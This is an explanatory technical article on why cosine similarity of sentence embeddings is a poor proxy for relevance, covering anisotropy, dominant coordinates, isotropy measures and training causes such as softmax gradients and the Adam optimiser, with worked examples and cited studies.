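# Why cosine similarity of sentence embeddings fails as a measure of relevance

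## What a sentence embedding is and what cosine similarity measures

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that a language model produces for a piece of text. Software compares two texts by treating their lists as arrows in space and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Search engines use this cosine to rank passages, and chatbots use it to fetch documents before they answer. Other programs use it to merge duplicates or to reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. In most of these uses, the cosine serves as a "proxy for relevance" (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*). The proxy often works, but it also fails in ways that users notice. Unrelated texts can score high, and a passage that answers a question can score about the same as one that merely repeats it.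 Researchers disagree about the cause, and their disagreement depends on details of how the score is produced.

### From tokens to one vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, a step called attention. So "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan" but ends with a different one in each. For a text of n tokens, the model outputs n vectors of d numbers each.

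Comparing texts of different lengths calls for one vector per text, and the step that gets there is pooling. The most common kind, mean pooling, is a plain average of the token vectors x₁ to xₙ:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Some encoders (models that turn a text into a vector) instead keep only the final vector of a special token, which BERT, a 2018 Google language model, puts at the start of every text. Models that write text process it from left to right, so only the last token's vector is computed from the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains why that vector can serve as a summary. Another alternative, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each coordinate, which preserves signals that only a few tokens carry but makes the result sensitive to outliers.

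EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, has 24 layers that produce a 768-number vector for each token. Mean pooling averages these vectors, then two linear maps expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it to a 768-number embedding. In *EmbeddingGemma*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) also tried pooling with learned weights, but simpler pooling methods tended to do better, even though they have no weights to learn.

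Averaging a text's token vectors discards information about how they are scattered. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Mean Pooling Works* that two texts can have nearly the same mean even when their token vectors are scattered in quite different patterns. They score this loss from 0 to 1 as (1 − a) × b, where a is the distance between the two means and b is the distance between the two patterns of scatter, so the score is high when the means are close but the patterns are far apart. On 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a descendant of BERT fine-tuned for comparing texts. Seven of the eight fine-tuned models scored lower than their parent model, while all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored higher. Mean pooling is therefore probably not the main reason cosine similarity fails to measure relevance, at least in models like GTE-base.

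A raw encoder, such as BERT, is a language model with only its original training, which did not involve comparing whole texts. An embedding model, such as GTE-base, has had further training for that purpose. This is usually contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the others apart. Findings about raw encoders often do not apply to embedding models.

### The cosine itself

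For two vectors u and v, cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If v is made ten times longer, (40, 30), the dot product rises to 240 and the straight-line distance between the two points grows from about 1.4 to 45, but the cosine is still 0.96.

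The oldest argument for cosine similarity is that it ignores vector length. Gerard Salton and his colleagues built the SMART retrieval system around vectors of word counts, with the user's query as a point in the same space as the documents, and sorted the documents by their distance from it. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) explains that when words are represented by count vectors, a frequent word has a long vector and a rare word a short one, but the two may be synonyms, so only the angle should matter. Cosine stayed in use after count vectors were replaced, and *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for text ever since. It is less clear that length can be ignored in a transformer's vectors, which are not word counts.

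The stronger argument for sentence embeddings today is that they require less computation. A transformer can also compare two texts by processing them together, which is often more accurate but requires running the model once per pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way would take 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on a graphics card of the time. With one vector per sentence, the same job took 10,000 runs, or about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines.

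Cosine also works with the indexes that databases use to find the nearest vectors without checking every one. Software commonly scales all vectors to length 1, which makes the squared distance between two of them equal to 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the nearest vector is always the one with the highest cosine. Reimers and Gurevych note that such an index cuts the time needed to find the closest match to a new question among the more than 40 million on Quora from 50 hours to a few milliseconds. They also tried Euclidean and Manhattan distance and got roughly the same results, so switching to another simple distance is unlikely to fix a bad set of vectors.

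### What an unrelated pair should score

Whether a cosine of 0.3 is high depends on the typical cosine between unrelated texts. For a first guess, we can assume that an encoder spreads its vectors evenly over the sphere of length-1 vectors in d dimensions, and that unrelated texts land at independent random points. If we rotate the sphere so that one of two such vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine's typical deviation from 0 is therefore 1/√d.

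For d = 768, the cosine between two random vectors typically deviates from 0 by 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that over 99.7% of random pairs would fall within ±0.108. Flat drawings are a poor guide here because in a plane the typical deviation is 0.71, and random arrows often point in similar directions. The density of the cosine at a value z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d − 3)/2). With 768 dimensions the exponent is 382.5, so a cosine of 0.2 is about six million times less likely than one near 0.

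If embeddings were spread evenly across all directions, a cosine of 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence that two texts are related. Real encoders seldom meet this condition. Their vectors tend to point in a similar direction or to vary mostly along a few directions, a property called anisotropy, and the average cosine between unrelated texts (the baseline similarity) can then be far above 0. The paper on retrievers sensibly treats the ±0.108 band as an ideal and builds a second reference distribution from the retriever's own vectors by randomly reversing the differences it is studying. An observed similarity has to stand out from the similarities the same encoder produces when the effect is absent.

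Some developers train embeddings to spread evenly. Schechter Vera and colleagues train EmbeddingGemma with a penalty on large squared dot products between different queries in a batch, and between different passages. They took the idea from *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017), a paper on matching image patches, where the goal is to bring the average squared dot product of non-matching pairs close to 1/d, the value for random points. Such a penalty encourages even spread but doesn't guarantee it.

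### Four questions behind one number

People read at least four different things off a cosine.

*Similarity in meaning* is the degree to which two texts say the same thing. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard human measure, which comes from a yearly competition on semantic textual similarity (STS). Annotators rate sentence pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). For example, "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score a 2.

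*Sharing a topic* is much weaker and scores only a 1 on that scale. It is one form of relatedness, which is looser than similarity and also covers opposites. For example, Cer and colleagues describe "night" and "day" as highly related but not particularly similar.

*Relevance* is whether a text bears on a question in the way the asker needs. Assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, grade passages from 0 to 3. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a passage graded 3 contains the exact answer, a 2 has some answer that may be unclear or buried, a 1 "seems related to the query but does not answer it", and a 0 has nothing to do with the query. Grades 1 and 0 both count as not relevant in measures that only distinguish relevant from not relevant.

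A text is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the existence of a plausible answer given the information in the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The paper introduced the term partly because "relevant" had come to mean anything from containing the answer to merely being on the topic.

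Consider the question "On what date did the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" and four candidate passages:

| Passage | Same meaning as the question | Same topic | Relevant | Sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. "What was the date of the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge's collapse?" | yes | yes | no | no |
| B. "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet." | no | yes | no | no |
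| C. "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940." | no | yes | yes | no |
| D. "On 7 November 1940, wind brought down the original bridge over the Tacoma Narrows." | no | yes | yes | yes |

All four passages are on the same topic. Passage A is the closest in meaning but useless to the asker. A TREC assessor would probably give C a 2 because it gives part of the date, but it doesn't contain enough to answer the question in full. A passage that gave the wrong date for the collapse, such as 7 November 1950, would still be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supplies a plausible answer.

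These distinctions occur in real evaluation data. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports the grades from past TREC pools, the sets of passages that go to human assessors. The assessors gave 64% of the passages a 0 and another 17% a 1, although most of the passages shared words with the query.

An encoder's training determines which of the four questions its cosine comes closest to answering. EmbeddingGemma, for instance, is trained on pairs of queries and matching passages, each prefixed with a short label describing the task. This can bring a question close to its answer even though they differ in meaning. But each pair of vectors still yields one number, and the passage that should rank first for meaning (A) is not the one that should rank first for sufficiency (D).

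### Ordering and thresholds

A search engine sorts candidates by cosine similarity and returns the top few, so only the order matters. The value itself matters in a cache of stored answers or a duplicate filter, which accepts a pair when the cosine reaches a fixed value, often around 0.8.

Suppose one encoder gives passages A, C, D and B cosines of 0.93, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86 with the question, and another gives them 0.71, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.20. Both rank the passages in the same order, so they produce the same search results. But with a threshold of 0.8, the first accepts every passage and the second accepts none. Stretching the first encoder's scores over a wider range could fix the threshold problem. It can't fix the ranking, which is wrong for anyone who wants the date, because any formula that always turns a higher cosine into a higher score keeps the passages in the same order.

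The usual test of an encoder looks only at order. Spearman correlation replaces each list of scores by ranks and measures how well the ranks agree, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order. Without ties, for n items whose ranks differ by D₁ to Dₙ, it is

ρ = 1 − 6(D₁² + … + Dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

If an assessor ranks the passages by usefulness (D, C, A, B), the rank differences from either encoder are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. With the same encoder scores, ρ = 1 if the assessor instead ranks the passages by closeness in meaning to the question (A, C, D, B).

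Reimers and Gurevych used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, instead of Pearson correlation, which the STS competition used and which also depends on their spacing. Averaged over seven sets of human similarity ratings, raw BERT's correlation was only 0.29 with its special first token and 0.55 with mean pooling. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 0.61, and Reimers and Gurevych's fine-tuned BERT reached 0.75. Raw BERT therefore orders pairs badly, and rescaling its scores would not help.

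Tacheny (2026) observes in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that strictly increasing transformations of the scores don't change their Spearman correlation, so an encoder that gives every pair a score between 0.85 and 0.95 can still have a perfect correlation. Spearman correlation also pools pairs that never compete with each other, whereas a search engine needs to order the candidates for a single question correctly.

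There are three explanations for cosine's failures. The first is that anisotropy and the pull of common words distort the angles between vectors, so the vectors need repair. The second is that cosine ranks passages mostly correctly but its scale is wrong, so the scores need calibration with an order-preserving function that gives each one a stated meaning. The third is that similarity is the wrong quantity to measure, because even a perfect measure of it would not show whether a passage is relevant to a question or sufficient to answer it.

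## The first view: crowded vector spaces make unrelated texts look similar

Unrelated texts get a high cosine if all of an encoder's vectors share a large component. The cosine then mostly reflects that component, even though the encoder may well have captured what each text means.

### The arithmetic of a shared part

Suppose every vector is a sum m + x. The shared part m is the same for all texts and has length 3. The individual part x differs from text to text, has length 1 and lies at right angles to m. By Pythagoras' theorem, each full vector has length √(9 + 1) = √10. For two texts with individual parts x and y, the dot products of m with x and y are 0, so

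cos(m + x, m + y) = (m · m + x · y) / (√10 × √10) = (9 + x · y) / 10

Because x and y have length 1, x · y is simply the cosine between the individual parts.

| Pair | Cosine of the full vectors | Cosine after subtracting m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 0.90 | 0 |
| Similar individual parts | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Opposed individual parts | 0.82 | −0.8 |

Scores that could range from −1 to 1 now fall between 0.8 and 1, so a cache with a threshold of 0.8 would accept every pair. If the shared part had length 10, every pair would score above 0.98.

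The order of the pairs is preserved here only because all the individual parts are equally long. Two unrelated texts whose individual parts have length 0.5 have a cosine of 9/9.25, or 0.973. Two related texts with individual parts of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 between those parts score (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96, so the unrelated pair ranks higher. Subtracting m restores the correct order, with the unrelated pair at 0 and the related pair at 0.6. A shared part can therefore cause ranking errors as well as inflated scores.

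Mean pooling can make this worse. Averaging the token vectors of a text leaves m intact, while individual parts that point in different directions partly cancel. If the individual parts of 16 tokens are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/4, and two unrelated 16-token texts score 0.993. Tokens in a real text have more in common, so their individual parts cancel less, but the text's vector will still usually lie closer to m than its tokens' vectors do.

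### The narrow cone

Most of this debate goes back to a measurement in Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* It covered three language models: the 2-layer recurrent network ELMo and two 12-layer transformers, BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The text came from the STS competitions of 2012 to 2016, and Ethayarajh used only words that appeared in at least five different contexts. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarity between them.

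The average cosine similarity between words was above 0, the value for evenly spread vectors, in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters alone. Higher layers generally had higher averages, though BERT's eleventh layer exceeded its twelfth. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, where the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone, a phrase others still use.

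The paper's main subject was how much a word's vector changes with its context, measured by the average cosine between occurrences of the same word. A value of 0.95 looks like very little change. But if random words average 0.99, occurrences of the same word are actually further apart than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline of the same layer:

adjusted similarity = average cosine for the word − average cosine of random word occurrences

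On the adjusted scale, two words from the same sentence were hardly more similar in most layers of GPT-2 than two random words.

This correction moves the zero point but doesn't restore the scale. In the example above, subtracting the baseline of 0.90 from the three scores gives 0, 0.08 and −0.08, whereas subtracting m from the vectors gives 0, 0.8 and −0.8. Subtracting the same number from every score in a layer also leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

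### A few coordinates can supply most of the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of the space's coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so the average of each term is that coordinate's contribution to the baseline. They computed these averages over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for four transformers with 768 coordinates each and for two older sets of word vectors with 300.

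They also checked whether the same coordinates determine which pairs score higher. A coordinate with a large but constant value adds about the same amount to every cosine, so the differences between pairs come from the other coordinates. They deleted either the largest contributor or the three largest, recomputed the cosines and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for.

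| Model and layer | Baseline | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| GloVe (no layers) | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.987 | 0.954 |

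In BERT's eleventh layer, deleting one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changes which tokens look similar. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

These coordinates have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that they respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. The models depend on these coordinates much less than the cosine does. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet made almost no difference to the words the model predicted. In BERT, the gap between the model's dependence and the cosine's was smaller.

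The remedy they recommend is standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none can dominate through size alone. They tested it on four collections of word pairs with human similarity ratings, 4,577 pairs in all, using word vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences. Agreement with the ratings improved in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to lose word meaning, but after standardisation they did about as well as the middle layers, or better.

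That is the best evidence for the geometric view so far, because a simple rescaling made cosine similarity reflect information the vectors already contained. But it concerns single words in raw encoders from 2018 and 2019, so it does not show what happens with whole texts in a fine-tuned embedding model.

### Two defects and four measures

Standardisation subtracts the mean vector and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean helped most of the models in *All Bark and No Bite*, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates varied so much from token to token that they still dominated the cosine. A shared mean and a dominant direction of variance are different problems, and the usual measures of anisotropy each detect only one of them.

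*Mean random-pair cosine* is the baseline similarity, and it detects a direction shared across the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) computes it over 10,000 random pairs and adds a more direct test, the mean-norm ratio. This is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In the example with lengths 3 and 1, the ratio is 3/√10 = 0.95 if the individual parts average to zero. Squaring it gives the baseline similarity, 0.90. Neither measure tests whether the vectors vary mostly along a few directions after the mean is subtracted.

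*Share of variance in the top direction* is the variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most, divided by their total variance. It doesn't reflect the mean or how the remaining variance is spread across other directions, so a space that uses 10 of its 768 dimensions equally scores only 0.10, even though 758 dimensions go unused. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses a variant that takes the single coordinate with the most variance. This is easier to compute, but it depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the whole space would change it without changing any cosine.

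*Participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. For variances λ₁ to λ_d along the principal directions,

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

It equals k when k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. It ignores the mean too.

*IsoScore* comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, and runs from 0, when all variance lies along one line, to 1, when it is the same in every direction. Its definition has several steps: rescale the list of variances to length √d, measure its distance from a list of ones, and convert that distance to a fraction of the dimensions. The algebra collapses to

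IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

so IsoScore is the participation ratio on a 0-to-1 scale, with the same blind spot for the mean.

Two sets of four vectors in the plane show why one measure is not enough. Set A is (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1). Set B is (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1). The mean cosine is the average over pairs of vectors drawn independently, so the same vector can come up twice.

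| Measure | Set A: shared mean | Set B: dominant direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean random-pair cosine | 0.995 | 0 |
| Share of variance in the top direction | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.02 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.02 |

In set A, every pair of vectors has a cosine close to 1, although the vectors vary equally in both directions around their mean. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), fixes this. Set B has a mean of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Its cosines are all close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the first coordinates have the same sign, and the second coordinate has little effect. If the first coordinate recorded punctuation and the second recorded meaning, the cosine would mostly measure similarity in punctuation. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives the two coordinates equal weight.

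Rudman and colleagues argue that mean cosine does not measure isotropy, because isotropy describes how variance is distributed and centring any set of vectors brings their mean cosine close to 0. They also found no significant drop in IsoScore from early to late layers, although mean cosine makes the late layers look much less isotropic. They are right about the definition, but interpreting a raw cosine of 0.9 still requires knowing about the mean of the vectors, which IsoScore leaves out by design.

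In recent models, too, one defect can be reduced without reducing the other. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, continued the training of nine open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on text in African languages, with a penalty on the average cosine between token vectors. In the final layer, the average cosine fell by 0.18 to 0.69, depending on the model, while IsoScore stayed the same or got worse, by at most 0.011. A different penalty, aimed at uneven variance, raised IsoScore in all nine models but also slightly raised the average cosine in three of them.

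Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, report a case in which a dominant direction seems to harm retrieval. They trained two versions of a Turkish encoder with the same architecture, corpus and number of steps, but different word-prediction tasks. Both had extreme baselines, 0.973 and 0.960. The top direction held 28% of the variance in the first version and 12% in the second. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors had similar average accuracy, 78.6% and 79.2%. But in a cosine search of a Turkish collection of questions and passages, recall in the top ten was 9.9% for the first version and 26.3% for the second.

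A trained classifier can learn to ignore a direction that carries no useful information, but cosine similarity uses every direction without reweighting it. This fits the geometric view well, since the two versions seem to contain similar information and differ in how much of it cosine similarity reflects. However, the evidence comes from one pair of short training runs, and the different training tasks may have changed more than the geometry.

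### What unrelated texts score under current encoders

Several groups published baselines in 2026. Parupudi measured them on English sentences from seven datasets, and Yılmaz and colleagues on 400 Turkish sentences. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan) used 2,168 real invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee) tested biomedical encoders on pairs of phrases from unrelated fields.

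| Encoder | Kind | Baseline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | raw | 0.996 | Parupudi |
| MoganBert-TR | raw | 0.98 | Yılmaz and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, mean pooling | raw | 0.93 to 0.97 | Ceccherini and colleagues |
| PubMedBERT | raw | 0.91 | Biswas and colleagues |
| BERTurk | raw | 0.78 | Yılmaz and colleagues |
| BioBERT | raw | 0.76 | Biswas and colleagues |
| E5-large | fine-tuned | about 0.70 | Parupudi |
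| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | fine-tuned | 0.28 to 0.50 | Ceccherini and colleagues |
| BGE-large | fine-tuned | about 0.31 | Parupudi |
| MoganBert-TR after distillation | fine-tuned | 0.085 | Yılmaz and colleagues |

The raw encoders all give unrelated texts cosines far from 0. Biswas and colleagues report that three biomedical encoders gave "cortisol" and "stock market" cosines between 0.77 and 0.93. PubMedBERT gave the highest, 0.932, which is above the 0.924 it gave "DNA methylation" and "gene silencing", a closely related pair. It therefore ranked the two pairs in the wrong order, as well as scoring the unrelated pair too high. The comparison comes from a company's test of ten pairs, so it is better read as an illustration than as an estimate of the error rate.

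A high baseline can occur without a dominant direction. GPT-2 has both, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. But the top direction holds only 8% of the variance in raw MoganBert-TR and 6% in BERTurk. Their effective ranks, another measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use, are also close, at 118 and 127. Yet their baselines differ by 0.2, which suggests a difference in the mean vector that each model's embeddings share.

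Fine-tuning usually lowers the baseline, sometimes by a lot. Yılmaz and colleagues trained MoganBert-TR to reproduce the vectors of a much larger embedding model, with a penalty for insufficient spread, and its baseline fell from 0.98 to 0.085. But E5-large, which also had contrastive training, still gives random pairs a similarity of about 0.70, even though no single coordinate accounts for more than 1% of its variance. A threshold of 0.7 that would be strict for BGE-large would therefore be nearly useless for E5-large.

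The baseline also depends on the texts. Ceccherini and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to embed the same invoices in different formats. When the texts contained the supplier's name, the date, the purchased items and the price, the average cosine between invoices was 0.28. Adding labels such as "Vendor Name:" and "Line Items:" raised it to 0.50, because every invoice then contained the same extra words. All of these texts are invoices, so even 0.28 is not a baseline for arbitrary English.

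Average cosine also varies by language, at least for token vectors. Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages and found that in the final layer of all nine models, the average tended to be higher for languages with less training text available. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Spearman correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine was −0.95. A baseline measured in English may therefore be too low for Yorùbá or Wolof.

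### Clusters instead of one cone

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed that all the vectors share a single part. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, rather than one crowded cone, in the vectors of models such as BERT. They argue that the vectors are isotropic within these clusters and surfaces. If so, much of the apparent defect of the whole space comes from each cluster's distance from the origin. This would also help explain how models with such high average cosines can work so well.

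Ceccherini and colleagues repeated the test with sentence embeddings. They grouped the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 vectors of their invoices with a standard clustering algorithm. The average cosine was 0.71 within clusters and 0.27 between them. After they subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors, the averages were −0.015 and 0.000, which they take as evidence that the clusters are almost perfectly isotropic.

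The conclusion does not follow from those numbers. Centring a cluster makes its vectors add up to zero, so the dot products over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, also add up to zero. Each vector's product with itself is positive, so the products of different vectors must average slightly below zero, however lopsided the cluster is. If the vectors have similar lengths, the same is approximately true of their cosines. Set B above, for example, has a mean cosine of 0 even though 99% of its variance is in one direction. An average near 0 after centring is therefore almost no evidence about a cluster's shape.

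*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) provides better evidence because it used a measure other than cosine. It found that BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic after centring each cluster, while GPT-2 remained far from it. It attributes its disagreement with Cai and colleagues to their reliance on cosine. Isotropy within clusters thus seems to be real in some models, but it is not a general property of language models.

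The existence of the clusters is easier to accept, but it also complicates the geometric view. The invoice clusters closely matched the suppliers, so vectors in the same cluster share some information about who sent the invoice. Subtracting a single mean from the whole collection keeps that information, but subtracting a separate mean from each cluster would remove much of it and make it harder to find other invoices from the same supplier.

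## Why training leaves vectors pointing the same way

Researchers have attributed the shared mean and the dominant directions in language models' vectors to the way next-word prediction treats rare words, the algorithm that updates the vectors, the attention mechanism, or the uneven frequencies of words. Some of these causes act on the word vectors that a model stores, and others on the vectors it computes for words in context. A text encoder pools the computed vectors, so evidence about the stored ones applies to it only indirectly.

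### How next-word prediction pushes rare words

To predict the next token, a model computes a vector h for the context so far and takes its dot product with an output vector eᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h) / (exp(e₁ · h) + … + exp(e_V · h))

Training minimises the loss L = −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. The gradients for the output vectors are

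∂L/∂eₜ = −(1 − pₜ) h for the correct token, and ∂L/∂eᵢ = pᵢ h for every other token.

Each vector moves against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards h and all the others move away from it. If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, their vectors move by +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, times a small step size.

Gao, He and colleagues argued in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019) that these pushes drive rare words together. A word that makes up one in a million tokens moves towards a context about once in a million predictions and away from the context in all the rest. Two rare words are absent from almost exactly the same contexts, so they drift in almost the same direction. Most words in a vocabulary are rare. In the English–German translation data that Gao and colleagues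 used, more than 90% of words each made up less than 0.1% of the text.

Their proof begins with a word that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every context vector, moving the word's vector along that direction always lowers the loss, so the best position is infinitely far away. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors (the smallest convex shape containing them all) doesn't include the origin.

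Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes this almost certain. This common step standardises the coordinates of a vector so that they add up to zero, then multiplies coordinate j by a learned number gⱼ and adds another, bⱼ. Every context vector it produces therefore satisfies

h₁/g₁ + … + h_d/g_d = b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d

The right side is the same for all contexts, so the vectors lie on a plane that misses the origin unless that side is zero. A rare word's best position is close to that of an unseen word, because nearly all of the loss comes from text that doesn't contain the rare word.

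The plane may be very close to the origin, however. If the context vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly within a plane 0.01 from the origin, their average cosine is only 0.0001. The proof shows that rare words drift in a shared direction, but not that the drift is strong enough to form a narrow cone.

Gao and colleagues observed a cone in practice. In a transformer they trained for translation, almost all pairs of word vectors had a positive cosine, whereas vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, were spread around the origin.

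The loss also does not correct a shared part once it exists. If every output vector gains the same part m, every score changes by m · h. The softmax cancels a change common to all scores, so the predictions stay the same while the cosines between words rise. Many models use weight tying, where one table supplies both the output vectors and the vectors that enter the first layer, so the shared part becomes part of every input.

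### The optimiser's role

The pushes and pulls in the three-word example add up to zero: 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this is always so, because the probabilities add up to 1. The average of all the output vectors therefore never moves under plain gradient descent, no matter how rare most words are. A fixed average doesn't rule out a cone, since a few long vectors could balance many short ones on the other side. But when Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained word vectors using gradient descent with momentum, the vectors' isotropy score came within 0.02 of its maximum of 1.

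Developers usually train language models with a different algorithm, Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a word's frequency, so rare words take disproportionately large steps. If the correct word in the example is 100 times as frequent as each of the other two, Adam makes their steps ten times larger relative to the correct word's. Ignoring momentum, the movements become +0.3h, −2h and −h, which add up to −2.7h, so the average moves away from the context.

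Their remedy, Coupled Adam, uses one running average for the whole vocabulary. They tested it by training pairs of models that differed only in this respect.

| Models | Measure | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 to 760 million parameters | mean-norm ratio of word vectors | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 125 to 760 million parameters | correlation of cosine with human ratings of word pairs | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
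| 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters | mean-norm ratio of word vectors | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters | correlation of cosine with human ratings of word pairs | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.66 to 0.67 |

This is the best causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, because the experiment changed one thing and the shared mean nearly vanished. A small shift remained in the larger models and grew with the amount of training data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes this remaining shift, but they did not test it.

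Batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also affect the table of output vectors. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models of 4 to 75 million parameters. Larger batches consistently gave the table a higher effective rank, meaning it used more of its dimensions, and weaker weight decay gave it a much lower one. But the vectors that the last layer computed for the final token varied little across the same settings. An explanation that holds for the output table may therefore not hold for the vectors that text encoders use.

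### Does attention produce anisotropy?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) reasoned in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that if rare words were the only cause, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. They measured the average cosine between token vectors in five such models. All five were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the three that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction seemed even more anisotropic.

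They then tested transformers that process speech or images instead of text. Every layer of every speech model had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers were also anisotropic, although one, MiT, appeared to be isotropic. Most of the image networks based on convolution, an older design, were isotropic. Rare words can't explain this pattern, because none of these models process text.

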